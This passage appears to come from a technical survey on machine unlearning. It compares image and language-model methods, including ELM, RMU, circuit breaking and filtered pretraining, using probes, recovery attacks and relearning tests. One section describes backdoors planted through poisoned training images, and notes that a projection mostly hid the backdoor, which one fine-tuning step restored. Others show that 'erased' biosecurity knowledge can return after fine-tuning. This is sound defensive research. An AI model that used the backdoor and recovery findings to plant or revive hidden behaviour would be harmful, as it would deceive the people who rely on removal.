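2. Compute the original model's probabilities for the changed image, set the forget class to zero and rescale the others so that they sum to 1.
3. Measure how far the unlearned model's probabilities are from these, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and average over the images.

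Suppose the original model gives a changed image of a dog probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for horse. Removing dog and rescaling the other two to sum to 1 gives 0.75 for cat and 0.25 for horse. An unlearned model that gives these same probabilities scores 0, and one that swaps them scores about 0.13 with natural logarithms.

Ha and colleagues also attack the model with five images of the forgotten class. They average the images' features and blend the result with the class's existing row in the head so that retained accuracy falls by at most one point. The table shows results for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class. The "nearest 2%" are the retained test images whose features are closest to the forgotten class. All figures except the damage score are percentages.

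| Model | Damage score | Retain, all images | Retain, nearest 2% | Forget, five-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 93.98 | 57.78 | 100.00 |
| Retrained | 0.238 | 94.71 | 81.11 | 58.70 |
| NegGrad | 0.327 | 81.37 | 37.78 | 2.54 |
| SalUn | 0.166 | 89.09 | 63.89 | 95.34 |
| DELETE | 0.122 | 94.03 | 74.44 | 83.84 |
| Spotter | 0.023 | 94.00 | 77.22 | 0.24 |

The retrained model has a worse damage score than SalUn and DELETE, yet it is the most accurate on the nearest images. The score therefore measures change from the original model, and some of that change is an improvement. The original model does badly on these images, probably because it mistakes many of them for the forgotten class. Accuracy on the nearest images is a better measure of harm. SalUn is 5.6 points less accurate than the retrained model on all retained images and 17.2 points less accurate on the nearest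 ones, so the overall average greatly understates the damage.

Spotter, Ha and colleagues' own method, trains the model to reproduce the original model's probabilities with the forget class left out, on both the forgotten images and slightly changed copies of them. A further loss term spreads the forgotten images' features apart by lowering their average cosine similarity. In a separate test, adding this term cut the share of the class that the five-image attack recovered from 99.70% to 0.26%, and lowered test accuracy on the retained classes from 94.19% to 93.91%.

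Unlearning can remove more of a class from a model's features than retraining does without harming similar classes. Spotter leaves far less for this attack to exploit than retraining does, and it is the most accurate of the unlearning methods on the nearest images. NegGrad also resists the attack, but it destroys accuracy on those images. Spotter's lead over retraining is less certain under other probes, because its spreading term directly counters an attack that averages features. A fully trained probe might still detect the class, and Ha and colleagues did not run one.

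Harm to people who resemble those requesting deletion could also go unnoticed if nobody thinks of them as a class. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that people who ask for deletion may share an age group or a region. A projection could then remove that group's features and change the predictions for everyone in the group who didn't ask for deletion.

### Whether extra forgetting leaves a trace

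Bhattacharjee and colleagues also object to over-unlearning because it is detectable. They cite Ha and colleagues, who did not test a detector, but they also provide some evidence from their own experiments. They used a simplified SalUn to delete 100 random training images from a CIFAR-10 model. A deleted image had a lower loss than an unseen image in only 5.7% of comparisons, compared with 48.6% for retrained models. Anyone who had the images could therefore pick out the deleted ones by looking for unusually high loss. When 5,000 images were deleted, the figure was 50.3%, so this test could not distinguish deleted images from unseen ones.

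A projection can make the deletion even easier to detect. If it removes at least as many directions as there are deleted images, it maps all of those images to exactly the same point.

Even when unlearning matches retraining exactly, someone who has kept the old model can tell which data was deleted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fitted small classifiers to frozen features of 2,500 images, then deleted 250 of the images with a method that gives the same classifier as retraining. An attack that used only the new classifier did no better than chance at finding the deleted images, but with both the old and new classifiers it ranked a deleted image above one that hadn't been deleted 95.3% of the time.

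Erasing a whole class may leave a trace because the resulting failure is unusual. A good face service lets customers recognise almost any stranger from a few photographs they supply. If a customer's classifier works for everyone except one person, the customer can guess that the service has blocked that person. This would apply even to ERASE-M, although detectors could barely tell its edited images from others.

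### Reasons to go below retraining

Lee and colleagues designed ESC for knowledge deletion, and SCOPE and one-point contraction are also meant to stop a new classifier from recovering the class. For that purpose, it doesn't matter what a retrained model keeps. Ha and colleagues argue the same, though they accept retraining as the reference when someone needs proof that particular records are gone. But many requests concern what a model can do, such as recognise a person, and for these they ask whether anyone can use the model to recognise the class or can quickly recover it. A retrained model can fail that test, as the 58.70% in the table shows.

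Retraining can also fall short when a request covers only part of the data that should be removed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding mislabelled images with a hidden mark to the training data. The model then gives any image with the mark the attacker's chosen label. When they retrained without the 10% of poisoned images that a defender had found, the attack still worked 76–100% of the time. A projection cut this to 1.5–7.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.2 points.

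However, the projection had mostly hidden the backdoor rather than removed it. In models whose last layer had been edited, one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images brought the attack's success rate back to 76–100%. The same step left the rate at 1–2% in a clean model.

### A reported three-way tension

Forgetting more than retraining does would be less attractive if it always ruined the model. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that no method they tested kept the model useful while making it forget the class in both its outputs and its features. They studied vertical federated learning, in which several parties each hold part of every input and send features to another party that holds the labels. Their probe only has to separate the forgotten class from the rest, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The table shows percentages for two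 of their seven datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays.

| Model | CIFAR-10: retain | CIFAR-10: forget | CIFAR-10: probe | X-rays: retain | X-rays: forget | X-rays: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 89.7 | 0.0 | 82.8 | 92.8 | 0.0 | 79.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.7 | 48.5 | 90.4 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Boundary unlearning | 47.4 | 0.0 | 86.8 | 77.9 | 0.0 | 94.7 |
| UNSIR | 23.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 0.0 | 77.2 |

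UNSIR leaves less of the class in the features than retraining does on both datasets, but it loses a lot of retain accuracy. Boundary unlearning also loses accuracy, and it leaves more of the class than retraining does. Training it for longer did not help much. On the X-rays, retain accuracy fell from 89.3% after one epoch to 68.2% after twenty, while probe accuracy stayed at about 95%.

Yu and colleagues say that the tension between usefulness and forgetting is not formally unavoidable, and results from other studies suggest that it is specific to the methods and set-up they tested. Deleting the class's output unit makes the model forget the class at the output without lowering retain accuracy, so usefulness can conflict only with forgetting in the features. SCOPE and ERASE-M, which Yu and colleagues did not test, largely avoid that conflict in the features a service releases. UNSIR kept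 91.84% retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Gao and colleagues' experiments, against 23.3% in Yu and colleagues' experiments, so much of the drop probably comes from the set-up.

### A request to remove photographs from training

If a person asks a company to remove their holiday photographs from an image classifier, they want the model to be free of their data, so the right target is a model retrained without it. If the photographs show dogs and boats, the model should still recognise them. If the photographs are portraits that formed their own class, a probe may still separate that person's face after retraining, but the company has met the request because this ability comes from other people's data.

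Going below retraining would work against this person, because unusually bad results on the photographs can reveal that the company once trained on them.

Linear probes cannot show whether the company has complied. When Yu and colleagues deleted 5% or 10% of the training images at random, probes separated deleted from retained images with 44.6–54.2% accuracy for every method, including retraining. A membership attack that compares the model with many others trained with and without each image is more sensitive. On Bhattacharjee and colleagues' small classifiers, such an attack scored 81.3% before deletion, 50.1% after exact deletion and 66.8% after a projection (50% is chance). A projection can score below retraining on a class probe, but here it left much of the images' influence in place.

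The company can do better than test if it builds the model so that exact deletion is cheap. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' design, the features φ are fixed in advance and the head is

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B,

where G is the sum of φφᵀ over the training images, B is the sum of φyᵀ, y marks the correct class and λ limits the size of the weights. To delete a photograph, the company subtracts its terms from the two sums and solves again. They extended this to models that also choose λ and label some of their own training images, and all 2,400 test deletions matched retraining up to rounding error. With hand-designed features, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 49%. With a large pretrained extractor it was about 98%, but the guarantee then does not cover the images that trained the extractor.

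### A request to stop recognising a face

Retraining is the wrong target for unlearning when a service must ensure that nobody can use its features to recognise a certain person. Ha and colleagues removed 500 people from a face-recognition model, and their five-image attack still recognised 78.90% of those people's photographs after retraining. After unlearning with Spotter, the attack recognised 7.12%. Accuracy on the retained people's training photographs was 98.89% with Spotter and 98.93% with retraining.

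For this request, no classifier should be able to recognise the person better than by guessing, even if a retrained model would allow it. The person's features should also look like someone else's, as ERASE-M tries to ensure, so that they do not reveal the deletion. The service should check its accuracy on people who resemble the deleted person, since accuracy is most likely to fall for them.

A person could make both requests, and the two can conflict. ERASE-M and SCOPE keep the deleted person's row of the head, which someone who wants their data gone may not accept. Spotter needs the photographs only during unlearning, so they could be deleted afterwards, but its training would use them once more, and the final model would still have learned from them.

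## Language models: probes after knowledge is erased

A language model is pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Retraining one without a topic means filtering the topic out of that text and pretraining again, which few researchers can afford. Researchers also usually want the model to forget a body of facts instead of a class. They test for those facts with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%.

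### What ELM trains a model to do

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). It trains a model to write about a topic as a novice would. For each text on the topic, the original model predicts the next token three times: with no introduction, after a prefix that presents the writer as an expert, and after one that presents the writer as a novice. The target probabilities are proportional to

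P(token) · (P(token | novice) / P(token | expert))^η,

where η sets the strength of the erasure.

Suppose a technical term and a vague word each have a probability of 0.5 with no prefix. The expert prefix changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice prefix to 0.4 and 0.6. With η = 1, the formula gives 0.25 and 1.5, which rescale to probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86. Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500, which makes the technical term practically impossible.

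A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original model's. For smaller models, a third term adds training on fluent text generated with the same formula. In Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, ELM changes only layers 4 to 7.

They compared ELM with RMU, which trains the model so that its features for forget-topic text match a random vector and its features for other text stay the same. The table gives accuracy (%) on biosecurity questions, cybersecurity questions and MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. The last column gives the perplexity of the model's answers about the erased topics, which measures how unpredictable those answers are to another language model.

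| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama3-70B, original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
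| Llama3-70B, ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 4.8 |

ELM lowers MMLU accuracy by about two points on these models, and by four to five on two others. RMU lowers accuracy less than ELM on Zephyr-7B but much more on Llama3-8B-Instruct, where it also erases less knowledge. ELM's answers are more fluent than RMU's on Zephyr-7B. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, RMU has the lower perplexity, but that is weak evidence of quality, since repetitive text is also easy to predict. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that ELM's text sometimes lacks coherence.

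### What the probes find

A language model's output layer is linear, like the head of an image classifier. The original Zephyr-7B answers 64.4% of the biosecurity questions correctly, so a well-trained linear probe on its last features should do about as well. Gandikota and colleagues' probes scored close to chance at every layer after ELM or RMU, for both biosecurity and cybersecurity. The probes scored higher after a third method, RepNoise, particularly on cybersecurity.

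With both ELM and RMU, text about the erased topic produces activations of unusual size in the model's early layers. With ELM the size returns to normal by the middle layers, but with RMU it stays abnormal through the last layer. Someone with access to the features of a model unlearned with RMU could therefore probably tell that a text concerns an erased topic, even if no probe could find the answers.

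*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports layer-by-layer probes of the same two methods, in which ELM's probe accuracy was low for some prompts but not all.

### A question probe is not a class probe

Gandikota and colleagues had no model pretrained without the topics, so they could not show that ELM forgets more than retraining does. Their results do look clearly better than those of the image methods, most of which left the forgotten class easy to recognise.

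A model retrained without the relevant facts would probably also score close to chance. An image probe learns what the forgotten class looks like from labelled images of it, whereas a question probe trains on some questions and is tested on others. The question probe can learn how the model represents a correct answer, but its training questions do not contain the facts needed for the test questions. Those facts have to come from the model's weights, which would contain little of that information if the model never trained on it. If retraining already brings the probe's accuracy close to 25%, an unlearning method can hardly lower it further.

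A probe for the topic itself is closer to the image case. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text from which they had removed medical content, either as whole documents or as individual tokens. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine.

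Rathi and Radford then fitted linear probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They suggest that the probe separates tokens the model has trained on from tokens it has not. Similarly, in the triangle example, images of an unseen class stood out because they matched no retained class strongly.

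Distinguishing neurology from infectious disease was harder for probes, which were tested on small models of 61 million parameters. The probes did substantially worse on models trained with token filtering than on unfiltered ones, but not on models trained with document filtering. Retrained image models showed a similar pattern after the larger deletions.

Rathi and Radford also applied RMU to their unfiltered models but did not probe the results. Neither of the two other studies of filtered pretraining discussed below fits the same probe to both filtered and unlearned models. There is therefore still no comparison showing whether unlearning erases knowledge from a language model's features more fully than retraining does.

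### Filtered and unlearned models compared by their answers

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data with biosecurity text filtered out and others on data that still included it. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Accuracy on unrelated subjects did not fall. That is slightly better than ELM's loss of two to five points on MMLU, although the models differ too much for a close comparison.

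They compared filtering, which serves as the retraining method, with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains an ordinary model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to the original ones. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, the circuit-broken model was slightly less accurate than the filtered one. When the models had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the other options, the filtered model was slightly less accurate.

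The two kinds of model differed more when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. The filtered models could use the passage because they lacked only the facts, not the ability to process text about biology. Circuit breaking blocked this ability too, so in this respect it removes more than retraining does, at least until someone fine-tunes the model.

A filtered model is also an imperfect reference, because filters miss some text on the topic and remove some text on other subjects. If a model was trained on the unwanted text only during fine-tuning, researchers can get a better reference by repeating just that stage without it. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) reports such a comparison on MUSE-News, a benchmark of news text. Four methods reduced word-for-word memorisation of the forgotten text below the retrained model's level, and all four substantially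 damaged knowledge the model should have kept. This fits the trade-off that Gao and colleagues proposed, but the comparison measured the models' output rather than probing their features.

### Why slow relearning is different evidence

A relearning test fine-tunes the model on the forgotten topic and measures how quickly the knowledge returns, whereas a probe leaves the model's weights unchanged. The two tests can give different results because a model can store facts that it no longer uses.

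Suppose the late layers of a model store 1,000 answers, and an early layer computes a key that selects the right one. Unlearning multiplies the key by zero whenever a question concerns the forgotten topic. Every such question then reaches the late layers as the same input, so no probe there can beat chance. Probes on earlier layers can identify the question but not the answer. All 1,000 answers are still in the weights, and fine-tuning on a few of them could restore the key and make the rest accessible again.

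Relearning is also an imperfect test, because fine-tuning can teach a model facts that it had lost. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a test that avoids this problem by training the model on some facts and then asking about others that the first ones should not help it guess. If the model starts answering those correctly, the information was probably still in its weights after unlearning. None of the techniques tested this way removed a significant fraction of the information.

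A model can also relearn slowly because unlearning has damaged it overall, so slow relearning is convincing evidence of erasure only if the model still works well on other subjects. The result depends on the learning rate and the training text as well.

### Filtered models relearn more slowly

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. A weak filter dropped articles about biology, and a strict one also dropped articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much biology text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model.

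| Method | Biology tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Weak filter | 85 |
| Strict filter | 92 |
| SGTM | 92 |

SGTM, Shilov and colleagues' own method, lets articles labelled as biology update only a small set of weights during pretraining, then sets those weights to zero. The resulting model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model did, and SGTM needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same performance on general text. SGTM may beat the filters because the labels miss some biology in articles on other subjects. A filtered model learns that biology as usual, but SGTM tends to direct it into the weights that are later set to zero. Shilov and colleagues do not expect SGTM to beat a perfect filter. Because SGTM has to run during pretraining, it cannot remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained.

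Rathi and Radford found a similar gap between RMU and filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered model, and a model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder needed 13 times as many. Yet before fine-tuning, the RMU model's loss on medical text was about three times that of the placeholder model, so RMU seemed to have removed far more knowledge than retraining would.

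In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biosecurity text, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training resisted. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biosecurity scores. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the biosecurity knowledge rather than erased it, because Wikipedia text on general subjects is very unlikely to have taught it again.

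ELM falls in between. When Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned it on the forgotten text, biosecurity accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, about a third of the way back to the original. Cybersecurity accuracy rose only from 27.2% to 29.4%. Without a comparison to a filtered model given the same training, it is unclear how much of the improvement was recovery and how much was new learning.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

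Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning restores performance to about its original level. They call it irreversible if performance stays low after fine-tuning and the damage is confined to the forgotten data, and irreversible catastrophic forgetting if the whole model fails to recover.

They tested six methods on two language models. The table shows some results for Yi-6B, which had to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. The figures are percentages of tokens predicted correctly. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retained text.

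| Requests and learning rate | Method | Forget: unlearned | Forget: relearned | Retain: unlearned | Retain: relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at 0.000003 | Gradient ascent | 65.4 | 76.6 | 54.0 | 65.2 |
| 1, at 0.000003 | Random labels | 77.7 | 78.8 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| 100, at 0.000005 | Gradient ascent | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 100, at 0.000005 | Random labels | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
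| 100, at 0.00003 | Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| 100, at 0.00003 | Random labels | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

After 100 requests at the lower learning rate, both models appeared to have forgotten everything, but they recovered fully. At a learning rate six times higher, they barely recovered, but they had also lost the text they were meant to keep. None of the main Yi-6B results shows irreversible forgetting confined to the forget set.

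A score of 0% is also the wrong target here. Unlike a retrained image classifier, a language model retrained without the abstracts would score above 0%, because it could still predict many of their words. A model that gets almost none of those words right has lost much more than the abstracts.

Xu and colleagues compared each layer's features with the original model's. The features kept most of their structure in the reversible cases but changed substantially in the irreversible ones. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that unlearning barely changed the features in the first two-thirds of the layers and changed them sharply only near the output. This pattern resembles that of the image methods that mostly changed the head. ELM changes early layers, which may be one reason its probe scores are so much lower.

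Xu and colleagues consider retraining too expensive to use as a reference, so their results do not show how fast a model that had never seen the abstracts would learn them. Some relearned models scored higher on the forget set than the original model, so the fine-tuning must also have taught them something new.

Later work suggests that some knowledge survives in the embedding table, which turns each token into a vector before the first layer. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 topics, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, then fine-tuned the models on a few paragraphs about each topic. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on multiple-choice questions recovered to 70–76% with earlier methods, including RMU, but to only 35% with a method that edited both the embeddings and the later layers.

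Before the fine-tuning, RMU had lower accuracy on the erased topics than the combined method (22.8% against 29.1%). It also kept slightly more general knowledge, scoring 62.2% on MMLU against 60.4%. A comparison based only on the unlearned models' answers would therefore have favored RMU, even though its unlearning was much easier to reverse.
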